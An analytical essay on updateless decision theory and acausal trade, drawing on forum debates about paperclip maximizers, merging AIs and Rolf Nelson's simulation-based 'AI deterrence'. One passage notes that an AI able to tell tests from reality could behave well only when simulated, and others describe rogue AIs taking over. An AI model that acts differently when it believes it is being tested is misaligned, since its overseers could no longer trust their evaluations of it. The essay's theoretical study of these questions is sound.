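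You lose only some extra money there, but a variant of a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill puts your life at risk. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box holds a glitter bomb that will take you hours to clean up. Omega put a live bomb in the left box if it predicted that you would take the right box on seeing the live bomb. If it predicted that you would take the left box anyway, it kept that box empty. You see the live bomb in the left box. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did.

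Judged by the prior, a policy of taking the right box on seeing a bomb almost always leaves you with the cleaning, while a policy of taking the left box has no downside unless Omega errs and you burn to death. The left-box policy is therefore better unless you consider death more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. Following it means taking the left box even when you see the bomb in it.

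Defenders reply that a person with this policy will almost certainly never see the bomb, and that it is unfair to judge a policy by the one case in a trillion trillion where it goes wrong. That is a good answer to someone choosing a policy in advance or designing an AI. But the person in front of the bomb, like the person who refuses to pay Omega, has made no mistake in arithmetic. They can accept every number in the defenders' reply and still ask why those numbers should settle a choice between a painful death and an afternoon of cleaning.

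A recent restatement presents UDT as a theory of commitment, which is meant to dissolve the disagreement. Nearly everyone accepts that binding yourself in advance can be useful, for example to refuse a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. You could commit, as early as possible, to doing in every later situation whatever you would have wanted to commit to. If you kept that commitment, you would act as UDT prescribes without having to claim that taking the bomb is rational at the time. On this view, UDT is about when you should have bound yourself to act differently from how decision theory defines as rational. It is a psychological question whether people could keep such a commitment when facing a real bomb, but an engineer could build it into an AI.

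This makes the theory easier to accept but creates a difficulty about timing. In the thread under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky described an AI that follows causal decision theory until 7 a.m. and then rewrites itself because it expects to meet Omega. The rewritten AI will take one box if Omega examines its code after seven, but both boxes if Omega examined it before seven, because a change made at seven can't cause an earlier prediction. Commitments justified by their effects therefore cover only later predictions, whereas UDT treats earlier and later predictions alike.

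Dai ran into the same problem when he tried the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". A commenter pointed out that a creator who follows causal decision theory, and thinks Omega may already have made its prediction, will program the AI to refuse. On the commitment account, this matters little because hardly anyone has predicted us in enough detail before we made the commitment. That is plausible for people, but less reassuring for an AI that hopes to deal with others who may have modelled its designers before it existed.

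### What the theory supplies for trade and what it assumes

UDT contributes two things to the idea of trade between agents who cannot interact. The first is that an agent's calculation still includes worlds that its observations have ruled out, so a benefit there can be a reason to accept a loss here. Forum members disagreed about how to understand this. Some thought that the agent still cares about merely possible worlds, and that after paying Omega it is glad that Omega paid out in one of them. Another reading is that the agent cares only about the actual world but judges its acts by a fixed standard, as someone might keep a rule whatever the consequences. The agent behaves the same way on either reading.

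The theory also counts every logical dependence on the agent's output, through any kind of program. Omega's prediction depends on that output, and so does the choice of another agent that reasons about S to decide what to do. As a commenter observed, such an agent may use facts about what S would do in many different states of knowledge. The policy of S therefore makes a difference in many worlds where nobody ever runs S.

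How much difference it makes depends on the mathematical intuition, which nobody knew how to build. Dai said in the comments that his proposal had "huge gaps". He had little idea how to handle logical uncertainty systematically, or whether maximizing expected utility made sense there, and in his post he called that part of the formula a placeholder. Elsewhere he asked how anyone could calculate the correlation between two agents, except in simple cases such as identical programs. Nobody knew how to assign a probability even to an unsolved problem in mathematics. His question about two AIs that hide their source code from each other arises from the same gap.

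He also described a case where a better intuition leads to a worse outcome. Two similar agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second sees the first one's move before choosing. Since S does not update, seeing the move does not by itself break the logical dependence between them. But if the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first exactly, its intuition assigns probability 1 to the same first move whatever the second player returns, so the second player defects. The first player expects this and defects too. Both would have done better if the second player had calculated less, but S cannot choose to calculate less because the formula takes the intuition's methods as given.

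Yudkowsky asked whether the theory would still work if Omega used an unknown digit of pi instead of a coin. In Dai's formula, the agent doesn't update on a coin toss because the weights for heads and tails are fixed in U. Uncertainty about a digit of pi goes into P_Y, which changes as S does more mathematics. An agent that works out the digit before it decides may therefore refuse to pay, just as if it had updated. Evaluating whole policies solves this only if the agent also settles on a policy before doing the calculation.

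The theory takes its prior for granted as well. According to a common description, an agent following UDT cares about each possible world in proportion to how probable that world seemed when someone wrote the agent's source code. One reader asked, "Seemed to who?" The date the code was written also matters. If designers build one AI while they think red is more likely and another after they have changed their minds, the first will pay in MBlume's marble case and the second will refuse. The two AIs will never agree about the bet, even though they have the same goals and may later see all the same evidence.

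Dai's most ambitious suggestion would avoid relying on the designers' evidence. He proposed using the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically as the default setting for a decision theory. The AI would then have preferences over all of mathematics and try to improve whatever parts of it depend on its decisions. Someone would still have to specify how much each structure matters, and Dai listed translating vague human preferences into exact ones as an open problem.

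UDT1.1 also covers only one agent. Its formula maximizes one utility function, with one set of weights, over the outputs of one algorithm. The numbered copies can settle on a common policy because they share all three. A Friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer have different utility functions and perhaps different priors. A policy that is best by one agent's formula may be poor by the other's, and neither formula includes a step for the two agents to agree on a pair of policies.

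## From one agent's policy to trade between possible worlds

Nesov and Dai moved from one agent's choices to trade between possible worlds in June 2009, about two months before Dai posted his decision theory. They did so in the comments on Dai's post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, which was about another subject. The post appeared on 7 June, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. The participants could already draw on counterfactual mugging.

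### A choice whose value depends on someone else's

Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world. Dai's post argued that it conflicts with the Axiom of Independence, an assumption of expected utility theory. If you prefer A to B, the axiom requires you to prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p to one that gives B with probability p, when both give C otherwise. What you prefer in one possible world therefore can't depend on what happens in another, so you can value an act separately in each world and then take the average.

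In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of the two of you to get a working vaccine, so you press C.

The value of getting vaccine A here depends on which vaccine your counterpart gets. Say that different vaccines are worth 1 to you and matching vaccines are worth 0. Suppose each total is the sum of two separate contributions. The original's vaccine contributes a if it is A and b if it is B, and the copy's contributes c if it is A and d if it is B. For the different pairs, a + d = 1 and b + c = 1, so the four numbers add up to 2. For the matching pairs, a + c = 0 and b + d = 0, so the same four numbers add up to 0. Both can't be true, so you can't value the two vaccines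 separately.

Cousin_it restated the example as a game for two people in numbered rooms and asked what was so interesting about it. Dai replied that game theory solves the problem without using the probability of being in one room or the other, so it was unclear what such probabilities mean. When a reader questioned the example in 2024, Dai thought that he had probably been assuming causal decision theory, and that the vaccine case was more an argument against that theory than against the axiom. But the puzzle mattered to his later work, and *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes indexical uncertainty among the problems that led him to updateless decision theory.

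### One global decision

Nesov responded that independence fails for every kind of uncertainty, "as possible worlds can trade with each other". In counterfactual mugging, for example, whether paying $100 on tails is better than keeping it depends, for someone who would pay, on what Omega does on heads. He regarded the independence axiom as an approximation that fails once minds can study counterfactuals. Unlike two copies in the same world, which can affect each other physically, possible worlds can bear on each other only if a mind in one works out what happens in the other.

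Dai asked what decision theory could handle this. Nesov answered that an agent should evaluate whole strategies, "so that there is only one global decision", and treat its individual acts as parts of the best strategy. An agent has to act the same way in situations it can't tell apart, but with more information it can choose an action that suits its exact situation. Dai's own theory didn't evaluate whole strategies until UDT1.1, eight months later.

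Nesov then treated the different actions of one agent as the actions of several cooperating agents with the same preferences. He thought the same procedure should also cover agents with different preferences. Each agent would work out the best strategy for the whole group and carry out its own part. The group would include counterfactual agents, which exist only in possible worlds other than the one being considered.

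The second generalisation extends the idea from one agent's policy to trade between agents, and Nesov gave much less support for it. Unlike agents with the same preferences, agents with different preferences disagree about which strategy is best. Nesov said only that they would compare strategies by expected utility or "some other order to that effect", without specifying whose utility.

One commenter challenged Nesov to give the theory a mathematical form, and reduced counterfactual mugging to two exercises. In the first, you submit a program that prints 0 or 1, and you lose $100 if it prints 1. In the second, printing 1 either gains you $10,000 or loses you $100, with equal probability. The best program prints 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and the commenter saw no reason why one program should be best in both. Nesov replied that this was a work in progress and he would have written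 it up if he could state everything clearly.

### An exchange between two worlds

Another commenter denied that possible worlds can trade, arguing that in counterfactual mugging the game is over once Omega asks for the money, so you should keep your $100. Someone replied with a case in which two agents want different things.

A world splits into two possible futures, each with probability one half. Agent A develops in one and agent B in the other. Each can produce either U1 units of what it values or U2 units of what the other values, and U2 is larger than U1. If both produce for themselves, each has an expected utility of U1/2, calculated before the split. If both produce for the other, each has U2/2. With U1 = 10 and U2 = 30, the four combinations of choices give these expected utilities, with A's first:

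| | B produces for A | B produces for B |
|---|---|---|
| **A produces for B** | (15, 15) | (0, 20) |
| **A produces for A** | (20, 0) | (5, 5) |

The sceptic answered that this was a standard Prisoner's Dilemma spread across possible worlds, and that anyone who wanted A and B to cooperate needed a mechanism that would also work for two prisoners in two cells. The table does have this structure, since A gets 5 more by producing for itself, whatever B does. The sceptic added that everyone agrees both would do better by cooperating, "but that doesn't make it happen." The reply had stipulated that each agent can tell whether the other will keep its side of the deal, as Omega can in counterfactual mugging. This would provide the missing mechanism, but the stipulation doesn't explain how it could work.

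Another reader accepted counterfactual mugging but rejected this deal, because A makes the goods for B in a world where B can't use them. The reply was that utility measures how well things go by an agent's own standards, so it has no location and isn't a material that anyone uses. If A's acts can produce utility for B at all, it doesn't matter where A performs them.

The reader then argued that A could not produce utility for B, because B is not in A's world. The defender pointed out that people care about worlds they are absent from. You would not, for example, accept a penny a day for life if it meant that everyone else would be tortured forever after you died. The reader then conceded, having noticed that the example of A and B already stipulated that A's acts could benefit B.

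The reader was right about the stipulation, but the deal depends heavily on it. The world after your death is still the actual world, and someone can care about it without caring about worlds that never exist. Such a person has nothing to gain from B, just as they have no reason to pay Omega. Only agents who care about possible worlds they know are not their own have a reason to make the deal.

### Dai's argument for a single compromise

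Dai thought that trade between possible worlds had "fairly radical implications". He put them to Nesov as a question, and the reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. Two agents in the same world who know each other's source code should cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.
2. If each of them adopts a common set of preferences, that is a way of cooperating.
3. The same holds for an agent and a counterfactual agent in another possible world, provided that each has identified the other.
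4. By repeating this, or by making a single global trade, all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents in all possible worlds should arrive at one set of preferences, which is a compromise between their individual preferences.

Nesov agreed that this followed and added an example in which a paperclip maximizer leaves humanity a share of the future for the sake of a Friendly AI that nobody built.

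Dai took the first premise from Yudkowsky. Later work on programs that read each other's code gives it partial support. LaVictoire (2014) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with programs identical to itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else. Moshe Tennenholtz published this result in 2004 in his work on what became known as program equilibrium. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only their own program. CliqueBot also defects against a cooperative program that differs from it by a single character. Knowing each other's source code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't explain why both agents would choose it.

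The second premise holds up well in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives (2, 2), mutual defection gives (0, 0), and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. Suppose both players adopt the sum of their payoffs as their common goal. The sum is 4 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does, so each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does. If only one player adopts the common goal, that player cooperates and gets −1, while the other defects and gets 3. The choice of whether to adopt the common goal is therefore also a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the original.

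This depends on the weights in the compromise. If the common goal gives weight w to player 1's payoff and 1 − w to player 2's, mutual cooperation is worth 2, and the outcome in which only player 1 defects is worth 3w − (1 − w), or 4w − 1. When w is above three quarters, exploiting player 2 is worth more than mutual cooperation, and player 2 would do better by refusing the compromise and getting 0. By symmetry, player 1 benefits only if w is at least one quarter. Any weight between these limits leads to mutual cooperation.

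In the third premise, the condition that the agents have "identified" each other replaces the ability to read source code, because neither agent can inspect a program in another possible world. A has to infer from what it knows that B would exist there, what B would want and how B would decide, and B has to do the same for A. Dai's argument assumes that they can. It also requires agents that don't disregard the worlds their observations have ruled out. Two agents in the same world can benefit from each other's help even if both update on everything they see, but an agent in A's position that updates in this way will conclude that B's help never arrives.

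### From two agents to all agents

Even if every pair of agents that met these conditions would compromise, it would not follow that all agents would, because some pairs will never identify each other. A and C may both have identified B without either realizing that the other is possible, in which case the third premise does not apply to them.

Other pairs have nothing to gain from trade. In the example with A and B, the exchange helps only because U2 is larger than U1. If each could produce 10 units for itself but only 6 for the other, the exchange would reduce each agent's expected utility from 5 to 3. The first premise is about agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and many pairs are not in one.

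The result of repeated compromise between pairs also depends on which pair goes first, so pairwise agreement does not lead to any particular set of common preferences. Suppose the two parties to each compromise give their preferences equal weight. If A and B compromise first, and then compromise with C as a single party, C's preferences get a weight of one half and A's and B's get a quarter each. If B and C go first, A's preferences get the half.

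Dai's alternative, a single global trade, avoids the problem of order but needs a rule for setting everyone's weights at once. Dai soon asked Nesov what that rule was, and whether it had to be so obvious that everyone could agree on it without discussion. In the two-player game, a wide range of weights led to mutual cooperation, which hid the need for such a rule.

### Merging machines and merging descriptions

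Dai had proposed something similar the year before, for AIs that could meet. *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), a message to a mailing list, compared two AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trading has the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts. Merging companies avoids some of those costs but creates others, because the people who run the merged company have interests of their own. For AIs, merging would mean building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they own. They would only have to check the new AI while building it. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one for this reason.

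Two months later he found a difficulty, which explains why he noted in his 2009 argument that the compromise preferences need not take the form of maximising expected utility. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 unit if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for example if they fight a destructive war.

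Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer could merge into one AI, which would have an 80 per cent chance of success if it tried to make paperclips and a 79 per cent chance if it tried to make staples. If the merged AI gives the two goals equal weight, it will always choose paperclips, so the staple maximizer won't agree to merge. Both maximizers might agree to a merged AI that chooses between the goals by tossing a coin. But an expected utility maximizer can't strictly prefer the toss to both goals, because the toss's expected value is the average of theirs. Adjusting the weights can make the merged AI indifferent between the goals, but any new evidence about its chances would then make it prefer one of them.

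In Dai's second example, two AIs with different beliefs find a safe. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility to each AI, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its own combination, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each combination a probability of 0.45 and expects only 1.35 units, so it leaves the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge. Agents from different possible worlds could easily disagree in this way, since they need not have the same prior.

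Agents in different possible worlds cannot build a joint machine. In reply to Dai's 2009 argument, Nesov said they don't need to, because merging "is just a way of looking at the system". He compared this to process algebra, a mathematical method for describing processes that run side by side. You can describe three cooperating agents as three agents, as two (one a merger of two of the originals), or as one. Each agent keeps its own preferences under every description.

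The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates his point. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, although each player still cares only about their own payoff. An observer can describe the pair as a single agent that maximises the sum of the payoffs, or as one that gives player 1's payoff a weight of 0.3 or 0.7, since any weight from a quarter to three quarters fits what the players do. On Nesov's account, agents don't need to rewrite their values, which makes Dai's conclusion seem much less radical. But his reply doesn't settle what the compromise is, because the same cooperation fits many different common preferences.

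Nesov suggested a condition that might narrow this down. Cooperation among all the agents has to be a Pareto improvement on cooperation within any subset, making at least one agent better off and none worse off. He also suggested dividing each individual into agents with more elementary preferences and applying the condition to all of them. Each agent's weight in the compromise would come from how much control it had over the world.

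The condition gives every group a reason to join, but sometimes no arrangement satisfies it. Suppose three agents can produce 300 units to share between them, and any two could produce the full 300 without the third. Every pair must then receive at least 300. Adding up the three pairs gives at least 900 and counts each agent twice, so the three agents would need at least 450 units. Since they have only 300, some pair would do better under any global deal by leaving the third agent out.

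### The core and binding agreements

Dai thought that Nesov's condition resembled the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. The core of a game is the set of feasible outcomes that no player or group of players can improve on by acting for themselves. Dai was just starting to learn cooperative game theory, and he later posted an introduction to it on the forum in July.

Nesov did not at first see the connection. He took the core to be a kind of Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own move, strengthened to rule out gains by groups as well. His own condition did not require stability, so the agents might settle on a joint strategy even though each could do better by departing from it.

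Dai answered with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (2, 2), (−1, 3), (3, −1) and (0, 0). Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. It is still in the core, because the defector gets 3 only if the other player keeps cooperating, and a player acting alone can guarantee only 0. Mutual defection is outside the core because the two players can do better together, and (3, −1) is outside because player 2 can do better alone.

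Dai suggested thinking of the game in two phases. In the agreement phase, any group may publicly leave and make its own agreement. In the action phase, no one can deviate from what they agreed to do. On this reading, the core does seem to match Nesov's condition, as Dai claimed.

The second phase assumes that deals are binding, which is what needs explaining. Tremewan's lecture slides, *Bargaining and Coalition Formation*, define a cooperative game as one where the players can communicate freely beforehand and make binding agreements. In a non-cooperative game, the players must have reasons of their own to keep any commitment. Agents in different possible worlds can't talk, sign anything or punish a breach, so they are in a non-cooperative game. The core describes which deals they would have no reason to reject if deals were binding. Without a contract, Dai's first premise has to explain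 why the agents would keep their deals.

The agreement phase is also imaginary, so no group of agents can publicly leave the negotiation. Each agent would have to work out by itself which groups could have left and what they could have gained, and the others would have to reach the same result.

The core also doesn't pick out a single deal, even for two players. Suppose they agree to choose at random between outcomes, taking (3, −1) with probability q and (2, 2) otherwise. Player 1 then averages 2 + q and player 2 averages 2 − 3q. Player 2 still gets at least 0 as long as q is no more than two thirds, so the core includes every agreement from (2, 2) to about (2.67, 0), and the mirror images that favour player 2. Nesov had hoped that his condition might explain what makes a cooperative strategy fair, but an agreement that gives one player nearly all the gains meets it just as an equal one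 does. Tremewan likewise presents the core as a description of what competition between coalitions may produce, and names the Shapley value as the concept meant to be fair.

### The word "cooperation"

A later commenter asked Nesov whether it was misleading to call any of this cooperation. On Nesov's account, agents could count as cooperating even if they never interacted and were linked only by a logical relation between their decision procedures. An agent might then bring about "Pareto improvements" by accident, if adopting a better decision procedure also determined what related agents did elsewhere. The commenter thought that this stretched the concept of trade too far, although it might still be enough for some sort of "acausal economy", whose results might not look like cooperation to us. The question was partly prompted by Nesov's post about the use of the word "blackmail" as though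 it were technically, and not just intuitively, clear which interactions outside human social life count as blackmail, trade or cooperation.

Nesov conceded the point. He wrote that it was better to say only that there is "probably some acausal morally relevant interaction", in which the agents pursue their own goals. He also disowned "Nesov_2009" for treating preference as a magical substance inherent in parts of things. This seems to refer to his proposal to divide agents into elementary preferences and weight them by their control over the world. If so, he had given up one of his two suggestions in the thread about where the weights in the compromise come from. The other was that the weights depend roughly on how likely an AI with those preferences was to be launched.

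The objection is weaker against the exchange between A and B, where each agent gives up something it values because it expects the other to do the same, and would stop if it expected otherwise. This description excludes agents that help others by accident and agents that would have acted the same way whatever the others did. The commenter's examples therefore count against describing every logical link between agents as part of a global trade, but they do not show that trade between two agents in different worlds is incoherent. Nesov's replacement phrase, however, dropped the claim that everyone gains, and an interaction in which agents merely pursue their own goals could leave some of them worse off.

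## The main example: an unfriendly AI and the friendly AI that might have been

In June 2009, Nesov agreed with Dai that trade between possible worlds should lead to a general compromise. He was thinking of a trade between an unfriendly AI and a friendly AI that people could have built in its place. He had noticed a few weeks earlier that the unfriendly AI would want to cooperate. Humanity would then get a share of the future even if it failed to build a friendly AI, and the size of that share would depend on how likely it had been to succeed.

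Nesov briefly described the example in the thread under *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. A paperclip maximizer wipes out humanity. It becomes reflectively consistent only afterwards, with a decision rule it has no reason to replace. It sees that history could have produced a friendly AI instead, so it gives human preferences some weight and restores humanity from whatever information survived the destruction. Nesov noted that the maximizer would in effect be building a friendly AI. In return, the friendly AI in the other possible world makes some paperclips.

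The two AIs never coexist, and the maximizer gets nothing in its own world for bringing humanity back. It gains only if it values paperclips in a world it knows is not its own.

The order of events is a problem for Nesov's story. If the maximizer becomes reflectively consistent only after the destruction, it must have started with some other decision rule. If that rule was CDT, the maximizer is like Yudkowsky's AI that rewrites itself at 7 a.m., too late to affect earlier predictions. The world with the friendly AI branched off before the maximizer existed, so rewriting itself can't cause anyone there to make paperclips. The story works only if the maximizer was updateless from the start or comes to accept updateless reasoning for some reason other than the effects of doing so.

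### Rolf Nelson's AI deterrence

Nesov gave some of the credit to Rolf Nelson, who in 2007 had proposed a way for people to influence a rogue AI they have no power over. Suppose that in 2040 either a friendly AI or a rogue AI will appear. The rogue AI's only goal would be to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it would be about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. In 2007 you publicly promise what you will do if the friendly AI appears.

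Around 2050, you will ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations, and to run the copy until it believes it is about to destroy mankind. If the copy goes ahead, you will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it reforms and finds a harmless way to calculate, you will let it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 will have read your promise on the internet. It can't be sure that it isn't the copy, so it may decide to behave.

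In Nelson's stronger proposal, you would promise to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then to keep that promise as though you had made it. This way, no one would have to think of a good promise in advance.

In a series of blog posts that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson worked out how much doubt the rogue AI needs to have. Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed and the other would accidentally build a reward-seeking AI, but nobody can tell which, so they toss a coin to decide who builds it. Suppose Alice is the one who would succeed. She announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will simulate the AI that Bob would have built. Bob's AI gets a reward of 1 if it takes over the real world without regard for people, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonable autonomy. If it is in Alice's simulation, it gets 0.999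 for leaving people that autonomy and 0 otherwise.

Let s be the probability the AI assigns to being in the simulation. Ignoring people is worth 1 − s and sparing them is worth 0.999, so the AI will spare them if s is more than 0.001. Nelson modelled this AI on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in the program that expresses it. The program for the simulation hypothesis could therefore be about 10 bits longer than the program for the hypothesis that the AI is not in the simulation, and the AI would still spare people.

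Nelson conceded that people would dismiss such an argument. The philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar scheme with a human target, Dr. Evil, and concluded in 2004 that Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson guessed that Elga would not give in. Nelson cared whether an AI might accept reasoning that a person would not.

Nelson thought the chance was small but worth taking, and listed ways it could fail. The AI's programmers might build in the assumption that its world is real. Its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. It might also destroy the world before considering the matter, although he added that it could later change its mind and recreate a world for people to live in. Nesov told a similar story two years later. A later commenter on the forum pointed to car manufacturers whose engine software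 recognised emissions tests and cut emissions only then. An AI that can tell a simulation from reality could likewise behave well only in simulations. *Message to Any Future AI* nonetheless revived the scheme, and addresses the AI directly, arguing that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence.

Nesov's version involves no simulation. His maximizer knows which AI it is and that nobody built the friendly one. Nelson's rogue AI can follow CDT and update on everything it sees, because it behaves well for a reward it may receive in the world it is actually in. Nesov's AI has to act for the sake of a world it has ruled out, which is a much stronger requirement. But it would still have its reason to spare humanity if it had proof that it was not in a simulation, whereas Nelson's AI would lose its only reason.

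### The example as counterfactual mugging

In the forum's open thread for June 2010, Nesov matched the example to counterfactual mugging part by part.

| Counterfactual mugging | The two AIs |
|---|---|
| **The coin lands tails** | People build the unfriendly AI |
| **The coin could have landed heads** | People could have built the friendly AI |
| **You pay $100** | The unfriendly AI gives human values a small share of its world |
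| **Omega pays $10,000 on heads** | The friendly AI gives the other AI's values a share of its world |

The comparison explains why an updateless maximizer might give something up, but no agent in the example corresponds exactly to Omega. Omega has no stake in the game and pays because Nesov stipulated that it would. The friendly AI gives up something it values, and only if this furthers human values elsewhere. It and the maximizer also have to predict each other.

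The coin also need not be fair. Suppose the friendly AI had a 10 per cent chance. The maximizer then gives up resources in nine cases for every one in which it would receive them, so to gain on average it must receive more than nine times what it gives, if each unit of resources is worth the same to it. Omega's offer of a hundred times the payment on a fair coin is far more generous. The friendly AI receives resources in nine cases for every one in which it gives them up, so it can give at most nine times what it receives without losing on average, which is exactly what the maximizer needs to break even.

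### When both AIs gain

Nesov gave no figures, so these numbers are only an illustration. Each AI controls one unit of resources in its own world. The friendly AI had a 10 per cent chance of existing and the maximizer had a 90 per cent chance. Without a trade, each AI spends everything on its own values. With a trade, each AI spends a tenth of its resources on human values and nine tenths on paperclips.

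| | No trade | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Human values, if value is linear in resources** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Paperclips, if value is linear in resources** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Human values, if value is the square root of resources** | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| **Paperclips, if value is the square root of resources** | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the linear case, no other split would do better. If the friendly AI gives up x and the maximizer gives up y, human values change by 0.9y − 0.1x and paperclips change by 0.1x − 0.9y. These changes add up to zero, so one side can gain only if the other loses.

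If value is the square root of the share of resources held, a tenth of a world has 0.32 of the value of a whole one, and nine tenths has 0.95. Each side gives up the part of its own world that it values least and gets a share of a world where it would have had nothing. A deal that gives human values the same share of both worlds benefits both sides if that share is between 1 and 19 per cent.

The stock paperclip maximizer values only the number of paperclips, and its value is linear in that number. Trade is still possible if human values have diminishing returns, because humanity can then in effect buy insurance from the maximizer, which profits by selling it. Suppose the friendly AI turns 90 per cent of its world into paperclips and the maximizer gives up 5 per cent of its own. The expected share of resources spent on paperclips rises from 0.9 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.945. Expected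 value by human standards rises from 0.10 to about 0.23, because having something in every case is worth more to humans than having everything in one case out of ten.

Comparative advantage could also make the trade worthwhile, as in the earlier example of agents A and B, each of whom could produce more of what the other valued. Suppose value is linear, but a unit of resources makes twice as many paperclips in the friendly AI's world as in the maximizer's. If the friendly AI spends 0.6 of its world's resources on paperclips and the maximizer spends 0.1 of its world's resources on human values, human values rise from 0.10 to 0.13 and paperclips from 0.90 to 0.93. Nesov's story gives no reason to expect such a difference, so diminishing returns are the main reason to think his trade is worthwhile.

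All these figures are averages taken before it is settled which AI will exist. *Acausal trade*, a later post on the forum, describes this as a negotiation before the universe begins between disembodied entities, one for each utility function. A maximizer that reasons only from what it now knows gives the friendly AI's world no weight, so every trade in the table is a loss for it.

### An unfriendly AI compared with no AI

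Nesov's comment in the 2010 thread mainly ranked three outcomes: a friendly AI, an unfriendly AI, and what he called Doom, a disaster that ends civilization and leaves no AI in control. A friendly AI is clearly best. Nesov concluded, surprisingly, that an unfriendly AI is much better than Doom, because it can trade with friendly AIs that might have existed and so gives human values more influence over the possible worlds taken together. He advised accepting an unfriendly AI in place of Doom if that reduces the chance of a friendly AI only negligibly.

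This ranking depends on the trade being profitable. In the illustration, a 10 per cent chance of a friendly AI and a 90 per cent chance of Doom is worth 0.10 to human values. Replacing Doom with a maximizer raises this to 0.32 if value is the square root of resources, but leaves it at 0.10 if value is linear in resources. The square root also supports a much bolder conclusion than Nesov's. Even if the replacement cut the friendly AI's chance from 10 to 2 per cent, the result would be worth 0.14 to human values, still more than the original 0.10. Few people would want to give up four fifths of the chance of success because of a formula chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Nesov's more cautious conclusion also needs an assumption of this kind about how value depends on resources.

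In another forum discussion of the same question, one participant argued that game theory applies only if you have some real control over the outcome, which people facing a powerful AI would lack. A second replied that this kind of trade requires control only in some of the possibilities the AI considers, and that the AI might treat people well because benevolent aliens could be modelling it and might reward AIs that do. The first accepted that this gave an unfriendly AI's future some value, but remained unsure how well the argument worked without a formal model.

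When someone later asked Nesov whether he still agreed with his 2010 comment, he said that the ranking was still his best guess but that he was "significantly less certain" of it. He said that other analogies led to different answers and that his own argument was not much more rigorous. He also didn't see how anyone could use these considerations in practice. The questioner suggested keeping an unfriendly AI ready in an "encrypted glass case" and starting it if disaster became certain, but conceded that this could easily go wrong. People would need to be confident both that disaster was otherwise unavoidable and that the AI would keep its side of the trade.

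### Human values as a tiny target

In the 2009 thread, a commenter found it suspicious that a maximizer would pick out human values. There are a vast number of possible preferences, and some conflict. If the maximizer gives simpler preferences more weight, something as complicated as human morality would hardly be worth considering.

Nesov replied that preferences count roughly in proportion to the probability that someone could have launched an AI with those preferences, and that simplicity has little to do with it. People were trying to build a friendly AI, so there was supposedly a real chance of one. Human values get a share for that reason, not because they are human or otherwise special.

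Another commenter asked whose probabilities these were and what information they were based on. If the maximizer can look back ten years and see that a friendly AI had some chance, it can look back further and see that humans might never have evolved. Then a huge number of other possible agents would also have some chance of existing, and their preferences would far outweigh ours. In the illustration, if the friendly AI's chance is one in a million and value is still the square root of resources, the maximizer will not accept a deal that gives human values more than about two millionths of each world.

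Nesov answered that the maximizer cares about counterfactual agents' preferences only if those agents would help it in return, so it must be able to work out what they want and what they would do. Before the first AI, there may be too little information about most alternatives for any definite trade to emerge, and these alternatives average out to nothing in particular. The maximizer and the friendly AI share a history until shortly before one of them appears, so each can get a much clearer idea of the other.

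This is a good reason to expect a trade with a recent alternative to be easier than one with an agent from a world where humans never evolved, but it does not determine how far back the maximizer should look. If its prior reflects the situation long before anyone could build an AI, the friendly AI is one of countless unlikely possibilities. If its prior includes the mistakes that led people to build a maximizer, the friendly AI may have no chance left. Nesov's trade works best with a prior from somewhere in between, and he gave no reason why a maximizer would have one. Even a recent alternative must be predictable in enough detail, which is a separate problem.

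### Would such an AI spare humanity?

People continued to suggest that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars for this sort of reason. In 2022 Nate Soares argued that people who expect this misunderstand decision theories such as functional decision theory, because agents that follow them do not cooperate out of friendliness. He imagined Omega's sister, Omicron, who fills the first box whatever she expects you to do. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice doesn't affect what is in the first. A maximizer will likewise spare humanity only if it gets more paperclips by doing so, which requires someone who gives it more if it does and less if it doesn't.

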